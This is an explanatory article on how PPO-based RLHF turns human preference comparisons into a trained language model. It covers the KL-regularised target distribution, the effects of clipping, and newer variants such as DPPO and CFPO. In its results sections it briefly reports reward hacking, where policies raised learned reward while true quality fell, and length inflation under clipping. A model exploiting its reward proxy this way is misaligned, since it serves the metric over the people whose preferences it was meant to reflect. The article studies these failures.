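# Whether the PPO objective represents human preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback

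## How PPO trains a language model on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People compare responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers apply RLHF after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues the text it is given and often fails to answer a question. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

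Most early large-scale systems used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the final step. In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here it is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. These systems restrain the policy by clipping each update and by penalising the policy's distance from the model it started as.

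### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF usually starts from a model that developers have fine-tuned on demonstrations, which are good answers that people wrote. This step, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model the question-and-answer format. A frozen copy of the resulting model serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, throughout RLHF.

Next, people compare responses. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, chose comparisons because people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and because comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. The model Flan-T5-XXL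 answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and told the user to verify this with recent sources. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. For training, the comparison becomes a triple: the prompt, the preferred response and the other response.

The reward model turns many such triples into a scoring rule. It is typically a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the reward $r$. The link between rewards and choices is an assumption, the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

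$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1 and the Zuma answer 0. The predicted probability that a person prefers Ramaphosa is then σ(1), or 73%, which is odds of about 2.7 to 1. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made:

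$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{other}}).$$

The loss for the South African pair is 0.31. It would be 0.69 if the two answers had equal rewards and 1.31 if their rewards were swapped, so training corrects the reward model most strongly on pairs it ranks wrongly.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 101 and 100 fit the comparison as well as 1 and 0, so developers have to choose a zero point themselves. The loss also produces the same gap of 1 whether 73 people in 100 firmly prefer one answer or every person wavers and picks that answer 73% of the time.

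### The objective and its target distribution

With a reward model in hand, the simplest plan would be to maximise the expected reward. The trouble is that the reward model has seen only a narrow range of text, and a policy under strong pressure can find odd responses that score well for bad reasons. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty. The result is the KL-regularised objective, averaged over prompts $x$:

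$$\max_\pi\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. One can estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

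Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for three reasons. It keeps the outputs varied and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their writing-style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because labellers judged only style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. On this account, some of what people want comes from the reference model rather than from the labels.

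The objective has an exact solution, and a few lines are enough to find it. For one prompt, write everything as a single sum over responses:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator in the last fraction is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let $Z$ be its sum, and divide by it to define

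$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. This is the target distribution of RLHF, obtained by multiplying each of the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and rescaling the results to sum to one.

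The South African prompt makes the formula concrete. Pretend that only the two answers exist and that the reference model gives the Ramaphosa answer 40% and the Zuma answer 60%. Comparing the two under the target distribution cancels $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{Ramaphosa})}{\pi^*(\text{Zuma})}=\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times e^{(1-0)/\beta}.$$

At β = 10 the penalty dominates and the Ramaphosa answer rises only to 42%. It reaches 64% at β = 1, 83% at β = 0.5, and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1. People's preferences are the same in all four cases. The target multiplies the reference model's odds by the odds of human preference raised to the power 1/β, and an engineer picks that exponent.

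β enters the target only through the quotient r/β. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β on its own therefore reveals little about how hard a system pushes. The Bradley–Terry loss does give the reward a natural scale, on which a gap of 1 means odds of 2.7 to 1. Developers often discard it. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the starting model, and then used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and β = 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. On that scale, with β = 0.1, the target distribution multiplies the odds of a response by about 22,000 for every standard deviation of reward.

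Training runs may not reach this target. Ziegler and colleagues ran a test with a known reward function, so they could estimate the optimum by sampling. After two million samples, the length of their main runs, their trained policies still fell significantly short of the best attainable reward, though more training largely closed the gap. They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the starting model. For some experiments they therefore let β vary, raising it when the KL divergence was above a chosen value and lowering it when the divergence was below. This keeps the distance comparable between runs, but it also changes the target distribution during training.

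### How PPO updates the policy

The formula for the target does not provide a way to sample from it, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that ordinary gradient methods also cannot differentiate the objective directly, because the policy generates discrete tokens. Instead, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

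REINFORCE, the basic method of this kind, changes the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) derives the corresponding rule for the KL-regularised objective, in which the multiplier is the reward minus the penalty on that response, $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This rule has two practical weaknesses. It raises the probability of a response with a positive reward even if the response is worse than the policy's usual output, and later samples have to correct the error. It also allows only one update per batch of responses, although generating them takes a lot of compute.

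PPO addresses the first weakness with a value function, another network that predicts the finished response's reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. The advantage, $A$, is how much better the outcome was than that prediction. In the toy case, a policy that gives Ramaphosa 40% and Zuma 60% has an expected reward of 0.4. Ignoring the KL penalty, the Ramaphosa answer then has an advantage of +0.6 and the Zuma answer has an advantage of −0.4, so the policy should shift toward answering Ramaphosa. Adding 100 to all rewards would not change either advantage once the value function had learned the new rewards.

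The clip deals with the second weakness. PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch, and after the first step the policy is no longer the one that generated the text. For each token the algorithm tracks the probability ratio

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token}_t\mid\text{text so far})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token}_t\mid\text{text so far})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in its current state. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximising

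$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],$$

and suggested ε = 0.2. (The usual name is PPO's clipped loss, though in this form larger is better.) The function "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2.

The two-response simplification no longer works here, because a real response has many tokens and each has its own probability. Suppose the policy gave the token "verify" in the Ramaphosa answer a probability of 0.10 when it generated the batch, and the advantage is +0.6.

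| Probability now | Ratio | Ratio × advantage | Clipped ratio × advantage | Value that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Raising the token's probability improves the objective until the probability reaches 0.12. Above that, the value stays at 0.72, so this token's term no longer pushes its probability up. The clip does not apply when the probability falls. At 0.05, for example, the minimum is the unclipped value of 0.30, and the gradient pushes the probability back up. For a token with a negative advantage, the clip applies to decreases instead. Starting from 0.10, a fall below 0.08 brings no further gain, while a rise is penalized in full. Updates for other tokens can still move a probability past these limits.

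After a few passes over the batch, the updated policy becomes the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and generates fresh responses for the next round. In the original tests of PPO, on seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy had 0 and the best result had 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Reusing batches with no limit on how far the policy could change averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random. Those tests trained small networks from scratch to move simulated bodies, which is very different from fine-tuning a language model that is already fluent.

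### What each limit compares the policy with

The clip and the KL penalty both keep the policy close to another model, so people often confuse them. The clip compares the policy with the one that generated the current batch, which changes with every batch, while the KL penalty compares it with the reference model, which stays fixed throughout training.

The difference between clipping and the KL penalty shows over many batches. If the probability of "verify" rises from 0.10 to 0.12 in one batch, the next batch starts from 0.12 and the clip allows a rise to 0.144. Twelve such rounds take it to 0.89. Each round stays within the clip range, so clipping doesn't limit the total change. The KL penalty accumulates. At β = 0.1, the penalty on that token is 0.1 × log(1.2), or about 0.02, after the first round and about 0.22 after the twelfth. If the token's advantage came from a small gain in reward,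 its probability would stop rising well before then.

Of the two limits, only β appears in the formula for $\pi^*$, so the target policy depends on β but not on the clipping range ε. Whether clipping still affects the policy that a finite training run produces is an empirical question.

Some of the confusion comes from the original PPO paper, in which Schulman and colleagues tested a variant that replaced the clip with a KL penalty whose coefficient they called β. Like the clip, that penalty measured distance from the previous policy. It performed somewhat worse than clipping (its best score was 0.74). The KL penalty in RLHF has the same name and symbol but serves a different purpose.

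Recent training recipes include or omit the clip and the KL penalty independently. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives an objective with both a clipped ratio against the old policy and a KL penalty against a reference model. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) keeps the clip and leaves out the penalty. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that does not use the clip.

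### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

OpenAI introduced PPO in 2017 as a general algorithm for control tasks and Atari games, with no connection to human feedback. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues used PPO with a KL penalty to fine-tune GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on labellers' choices of the best of four continuations. Labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original 88% of the time when the aim was positive sentiment and 86% when it was vivid description.

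InstructGPT made the recipe standard. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, screened for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and for skill at spotting harmful text. The contractors wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. They then ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, so each ranking supplied 6 to 36 pairs. The researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these pairs, then used PPO to train policies of three sizes, up to 175 billion parameters, on 31,000 further prompts that needed no human labels. The KL penalty applied at every token, with the supervised model as the reference.

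Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, the pretrained model of the same size, 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Those headline figures measure the effect of the whole pipeline, including the demonstrations. Comparing InstructGPT with the supervised model comes closer to isolating the preference stage, and InstructGPT won about 73% of the time. That is still a large effect, but it comes from the preference comparisons, the reward model and PPO together, and the experiment cannot separate their contributions.

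InstructGPT's objective also differs slightly from the one above. PPO training made the model worse at some standard language benchmarks, so Ouyang and colleagues added a term that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text. The exact solution $\pi^*$ holds for the objective without that term.

### What has replaced or modified PPO

PPO requires a lot of memory and computation. Wang and colleagues point out that the standard pipeline holds four models in memory at once (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function) and has to generate new text at every step. Liu and colleagues add that the result depends heavily on the quality of the reward model, and that tuning the KL penalty can substantially change the trained model's behaviour. They describe PPO as the dominant method of early large-scale RLHF and an important baseline in open-source work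 today.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues obtained it by reading the target distribution backwards. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so the troublesome $\beta\log Z$ cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone:

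$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{preferred})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{preferred})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{other})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{other})}\Big).$$

For the South African prompt, DPO raises the probability of the Ramaphosa answer relative to the Zuma answer, with both probabilities measured against the reference model's. When the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, DPO and PPO have the same optimal policy despite their different training methods, so a fault in the KL-regularised objective would be a fault in DPO too.

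Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a PPO variant that drops the value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical reasoning. The policy generates several responses to one prompt, and the group's average reward replaces the value function's prediction. Each response's advantage is its reward minus this average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four attempts at a problem earn 1 and two earn 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successful attempts have an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio.

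Much work with GRPO no longer involves preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, and the result replaces the reward model's score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; latest edition September 2026) describes RLHF as now one component of a longer post-training process, alongside supervised fine-tuning and RLVR. RLHF is still used for the part of training that no program can check, which Lambert characterises as largely style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. The book's chapter on reinforcement learning covers PPO, GRPO and newer related algorithms such as group sequence policy optimisation and clipped importance sampling policy optimisation.

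### Where preferences can be lost

A person's preference can be lost in the data, the reward model, the objective or the optimiser before it reaches the final policy.

Preference data may not measure what the developers intended. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisation models using 60,000 human judgments, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. For Reddit posts, labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers attributed this to some labellers using copying as a quick test of accuracy, having not been told to penalise it. The data also depend on the labellers' instructions. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers prioritise helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

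A reward model then uses everyone's choices to learn a single score for each response. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some labellers' choices predicted the choices of those labellers with 72% accuracy and the choices of other labellers with 70%. Part of that error surely comes from disagreement between people, which a single score cannot express. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the labellers and the researchers, and they did not claim to have captured human values at large.

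Even with a perfect reward model, the objective can nearly eliminate a response that a sizable minority prefers. At β = 0.1, the target distribution in the toy example cuts the probability of the Zuma answer from 60% to less than 0.01%. That is desirable because the answer is factually wrong. But suppose the prompt had asked for a poem, and people had split 73 to 27 between a rhyming and an unrhyming one. The arithmetic would be the same, so the unrhyming poem would almost disappear even though 27% of people preferred it.

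Finally, the optimiser may never reach the target, because it works from finite samples with an imperfect value function and a clipped objective, and it stops when the training budget runs out.

Researchers disagree about how much is lost at each point. They also disagree about whether the objective and the two limits on training represent what people prefer or distort it, and whether better reinforcement-learning algorithms improve the result more than better reward models and preference data do.

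## The view that clipping and the KL penalty only control training

People's judgments enter RLHF only when the reward model learns from their comparisons. On one view of PPO, everything after that is engineering. Clipping keeps each update small, and the KL penalty keeps the policy from losing what it learned before RLHF. If the finished model misrepresents people's preferences, the fault on this view lies in the comparisons or the reward model.

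The target distribution does not depend on the clipping range ε, so two runs with different ranges have the same target policy and should converge to the same policy. At the first gradient step on each batch, the policy is still the one that generated the text, so every probability ratio is 1 and the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient. A policy where that gradient averages to zero stays the same under either objective. Clipping can therefore change the speed and path of training, but not the policies where it can settle.

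The KL penalty needs a different defence, because β does appear in the target.

### The KL penalty as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) supplied that defence in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They begin with training without a penalty, where the policy with the highest expected reward always gives the single best-scoring response. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the policy explored every possible response and the reward model captured human preferences perfectly. They cite losses of fluency and diversity that researchers had seen in tasks from translation to code generation.

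Adding the penalty turns the problem into Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule takes a prior probability for each possibility, multiplies it by the strength of the evidence, and rescales the results to sum to one. The target distribution has exactly this form:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\;\underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}_{\text{prior}}\;\times\;\underbrace{e^{r(y)/\beta}}_{\text{evidence}}.$$

In the South African example at β = 1, the evidence multiplies the prior odds of the Ramaphosa answer by 2.7, the odds at which people prefer it. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 2.7 ten times, which ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength would justify. In Bayesian terms, training counts the same preference 1/β times.

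Maximising the KL-regularised objective minimises the policy's divergence from this target, so it is a case of variational inference, in which statisticians adjust a model they can work with until it is as close as possible to a distribution they cannot compute directly. The mathematics is undisputed. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states, and notes that the result was already familiar from research that treats control as a form of inference.

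Korbak and colleagues think the main benefit of this view is that it separates modelling, which means choosing the target, from inference, which means producing responses that follow it. Suppose a dialogue system must never swear. The evidence can be 0 for any response that contains a curse and 1 for the rest, so the target removes responses with curses and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Developers could reach this target by fine-tuning the reference model, or by sampling from it unchanged and discarding every response that contains a curse. The second method serves the same preference without gradient steps or clipping. A system can fail at modelling, because the target misses what people want, or at inference, because the policy does not match the target. On this account, clipping can cause only failures of inference.

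Korbak and colleagues also compare KL-regularised training with Generative Distributional Control, a method that minimises a slightly different divergence from a target and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. The two methods performed comparably. Since maximising reward alone leads to collapse, and minimising a divergence works without reinforcement learning, they attribute RLHF's success to minimising a divergence.

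The Bayesian argument justifies having a prior better than it justifies any particular β. In ordinary Bayesian inference, a model of how the data arose determines how strong the evidence is. Here, exponentiating the reward is a convention (Korbak and colleagues call it the standard approach and mention others), and people's choices don't determine whether a 73% preference should count once or ten times. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing such settings. They also take the reward model as given, while noting that it is only a proxy and that labellers often disagree.

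### When training stops early

Both defences describe the end of an ideal run. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which discusses RLHF as a way of conditioning a pretrained model, notes that fine-tuning with a KL penalty approaches Bayesian inference as it converges. It also reports that explicit KL penalties often change little in practice, compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance from the reference model. In a run stopped this way, the stopping point largely takes over β's role of limiting how far the policy moves. Many different policies lie at the same distance from the reference model, and clipping affects which of them the run reaches because it changes the path the policy takes during training.

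*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* points out that clipping has no effect when an algorithm takes a single gradient step on each whole batch, because the ratio is then always 1. Clipping starts to matter when developers reuse a batch or split it into several smaller updates, as they commonly do.

Even in the single-step case, the clip can act before the policy has learned anything from the batch. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that large systems use one program to generate text and another to compute gradients. Because the two programs differ in numerical precision and implementation, they can give the same token different probabilities even when the model's parameters are identical. For a rare token, a tiny difference in probability can make the ratio large enough to trigger the clip.

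### Why the clip treats rare and common tokens differently

Qi and colleagues argue that the probability ratio is the wrong thing to limit in a language model. Their main example compares two tokens:

| | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 |
| Common token | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

With ε = 0.2, the rare token's probability ratio is far outside the permitted range of 0.8 to 1.2, while the common token's ratio is just inside it. Yet the common token's probability changes by 19 times as much. If the advantage is positive, clipping removes the incentive to raise the rare token's probability once it reaches 0.00012. At an increase of 20% per batch, going from 0.0001 to 0.01 would take 26 batches, and the policy would have to sample the token in each of them.

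The theory behind PPO limits a different quantity. It guarantees improvement as long as the new policy stays in a trust region around the old one, and one standard measure of the distance is the total variation divergence, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over the whole vocabulary. This also equals half the average distance of the ratio from 1:

$$D_{\text{TV}}=\tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi_{\text{old}}(a)-\pi_\theta(a)\big|=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,|\rho(a)-1|\,\big].$$

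The clip depends on $|\rho-1|$ only for the sampled token, which is a single-sample estimate of an average. Qi and colleagues suggest that this estimate may be adequate for control tasks with few actions, but that it fails for vocabularies with a long tail of rare tokens.

Their replacement, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), keeps PPO's one-sided design. It stops a token's update only when the update moves the policy further from the old one and the divergence already exceeds a threshold, δ. Computing the full divergence would take too much memory, so the simplest version treats the vocabulary as two items, the sampled token and everything else, and measures the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. With δ = 0.15, DPPO lets the rare token in the table keep rising in probability but stops the common token from falling further. At δ = 0.2, which Qi and colleagues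 used in most of their larger runs, it would stop neither. Tracking the 20 most likely tokens individually gave similar results to the two-item version.

They first tested whether training needs such a limit at all by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy on these problems. Two methods with no limit on the policy's change collapsed, while DPPO reached nearly perfect scores. One of the two became stable when they blocked only the updates that had cut a token's probability by 0.5 or more because its response scored badly, which were at most 0.5% of all updates. This is good evidence that some limit is necessary, but it doesn't count against PPO's clip, because a fall of 0.5 always takes the ratio to 0.5 or below and an ordinary clip would have stopped those updates too.

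In a second, more direct test of the clip, Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with GRPO and removed the clip only for tokens whose probability was below 0.1. The model learned substantially faster, and removing both the upper and lower limits for these tokens worked better than removing either one alone. Removing only the upper limit kept the policy's outputs varied but brought little extra speed. When they removed only the lower limit, early learning sped up, but then the policy's entropy (a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability) collapsed and performance fell.

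In a related run, the tokens that the clip affected most often included many numbers, mathematical symbols and words that organise an argument, such as "Wait", "Next" and "Since", but also plenty of ordinary words and punctuation.

The larger tests used five configurations of Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, trained on about 13,000 mathematics problems. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, DPPO improved faster and reached higher final scores than GRPO with a raised upper limit. In one configuration, the GRPO run collapsed.

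### Other replacements for the clip

Several groups have tried to fix the same problem. Yu and colleagues proposed Clip-Higher in 2025, which raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. CISPO caps the weight that the ratio gives each token, but lets every token contribute to the gradient however far its probability has moved. Qi and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics. CISPO was one of the two unlimited methods that collapsed in their small test, and it collapsed again in one of their larger tests.

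Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, make the limit depend on the token's old probability. Near the old policy, the KL divergence that a change causes is roughly proportional to $\pi_{\text{old}}(\rho-1)^2$, so the same ratio costs far less divergence for a rare token than for a common one. Their method, Riemannian isometric policy optimisation (RIPO), gives every token the same budget by setting

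$$|\rho-1|\le\sqrt{\delta/\pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

On seven mathematics competitions, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 38.5% after RIPO and 28.5% after GRPO. However, RIPO's default clipping range (δ = 0.05) is wider than PPO's usual ±0.2 for every token, so the gain could come from looser clipping in general. A run with δ = 0.02 partly addresses this concern. Its range is tighter than PPO's for tokens with probability above 0.5, and the model still scored 40.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 31.7% for GRPO.

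*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cap on the divergence and calculates the largest and smallest ratios that any policy within the cap could give the token. The calculation is manageable because the extreme cases scale all the other tokens by a common factor, leaving only one unknown. Li, Wang and colleagues report consistent gains over GRPO and Clip-Higher on mathematics benchmarks with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

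*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization* (CFPO) replaces the cut-off with a charge that grows smoothly:

$$\rho A-\frac{|A|}{2\epsilon}(\rho-1)^2.$$

For the token "verify" in the Ramaphosa answer, with an advantage of +0.6 and ε = 0.2, CFPO's term equals 0.60 at a ratio of 1, peaks at 0.66 at a ratio of 1.2, and falls to 0.525 at 1.5. Because it falls above 1.2, it pushes the token's probability back down if updates for other tokens raise it further, whereas PPO's term is flat there and has no such effect. CFPO treats rare tokens the same as common ones, because the peak is at the same ratio however rare the token is.

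Solving each formula for a token with a positive advantage gives the highest probability that its own term favours in one batch:

| Method | Token at 0.01 | Token at 0.80 | Rewards in the tests described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO clip (ε = 0.2) | 0.012 | 0.96 | Preferences and mathematics |
| Clip-Higher (0.28) | 0.013 | no limit | Mathematics |
| CISPO | no limit | no limit | Mathematics |
| CFPO (ε = 0.2) | 0.012 | 0.96 | Preferences and mathematics |
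| RIPO (δ = 0.02) | 0.024 | 0.93 | Mathematics, coding and search |
| BandPO (KL cap of 0.1) | 0.13 | 0.93 | Mathematics |
| DPPO (δ = 0.15) | 0.16 | 0.95 | Preferences and mathematics |

The thresholds come from different papers and are not equally strict, but the divergence-based methods restrict common tokens about as much as PPO does and allow far larger changes to the probabilities of rare ones.

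Most of this evidence concerns tasks with checkable answers, where exploration can find a correct solution that the policy rarely produces. Cai and colleagues also removed the KL penalty from every method they compared, so they trained for reward alone, with no prior.

### Results on preference rewards

Only DPPO and CFPO directly address whether clipping changes what a model learns from preferences. Both keep the reward model fixed and change how training limits policy updates.

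Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with GRPO on two preference datasets, using Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. DPPO raised the learned reward faster and further on both datasets. They also evaluated a Qwen3-4B-Instruct model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses against those of a fixed baseline model. Longer responses tend to win these comparisons, so the benchmark has a second score that corrects for length.

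| | Win rate, corrected for length | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 59.4% | 69.4% | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 77.1% | 72.2% | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 80.9% | 79.9% | 2,003 |

These scores are from step 150, when the average reward was 51.3 with DPPO and 36.7 with GRPO. By step 450, DPPO had reached 70.3 and GRPO only 45.2, so the update rule had a large effect on how much reward the policy collected, and extra training had not closed the gap. But later DPPO checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval despite their higher reward. Qi and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking and chose to report step 150 for this reason.

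*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* describes a similar comparison on Llama-3-8B. The baseline was RLOO with PPO's clip on the updates. RLOO generates several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. The experimenters replaced the clip with CFPO's quadratic penalty and kept the default settings for everything else. They also ran both methods without the KL penalty.

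| | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | AlpacaEval, raw | Exact instruction following (IFEval) | Average of six general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 5.2 | 3.5 | 59.6 | 0.603 |
| Clip, with KL penalty | 7.3 | 18.2 | 47.0 | 0.531 |
| Clip, no KL penalty | 8.2 | 16.4 | 44.1 | 0.505 |
| CFPO, with KL penalty | 11.3 | 17.1 | 55.6 | 0.577 |
| CFPO, no KL penalty | 11.6 | 16.1 | 54.2 | 0.572 |

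With the clip, responses grew longer as the reward rose, which explains why the raw win rate is much higher than the corrected one. With CFPO, their length stayed stable. Replacing the clip raised the average on general benchmarks by 0.046, while removing the KL penalty lowered it by 0.026 with the clip and by 0.005 without the clip. In theory the KL penalty helps to define the target and the clip does not, yet the clip made more difference in this experiment. The experiment covers only one model with one default penalty, so the ranking might not hold elsewhere.

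Clipping therefore distorts runs of ordinary length, though how it does so is less obvious. DPPO collected reward faster than the clipped baseline and CFPO collected it more slowly, yet both had better length-corrected scores, so the problem with clipping cannot simply be that it slows learning.

### What keeps PPO stable

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, tested many common adjustments on a Chinese-language model with 7 billion parameters to find which parts of PPO a successful run needs. With plain PPO, the reward kept rising without a matching improvement in evaluations by human judges and GPT-4. The responses grew longer and more predictable, and the policy moved far from its starting point.

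Dividing the rewards by a running measure of their spread made little difference. Limiting rewards or advantages to a fixed range kept training stable for a while, but only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus gave lasting stability. Zheng and colleagues recommended the KL penalty because the entropy bonus was very sensitive to its settings. They concluded that constraints on the policy were the key factor in making PPO work.

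This supports half of the view that the limits only control training. The KL penalty did control it. But leaving the penalty out changed the behaviour of the finished model as well as the smoothness of the run, and the Bayesian account, which describes only the optimum, does not predict how a run will fail on the way there. (How well the penalty protects against errors in the reward model is a separate question.)

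Zheng and colleagues also found that, early in training, response length and predictability changed in much the same way under every method, which they suggest may reflect a bias in the reward model. This favours separating preferences from optimisation. However, they aimed for stability more than final quality and did not examine how model size affects the results.

### A constant that comparisons cannot fix

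A purely technical algorithm should also be unaffected by any part of the reward that carries no information about people's choices. This is easy to test with the zero point of the rewards, which comparisons don't determine. Adding a constant $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$ changes none of the Bradley–Terry model's predictions, even if the constant is 100 for one prompt and −3 for the next.

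The target distribution passes the test. The constant multiplies every term by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, and rescaling removes it. The exact policy gradient passes too, because probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[c(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big]=c(x)\sum_y\nabla\pi(y|x)=c(x)\,\nabla 1=0.$$

This is why researchers can subtract a baseline from the reward. Zheng and colleagues explain that a baseline changes the variance of the gradient but not its expected value.

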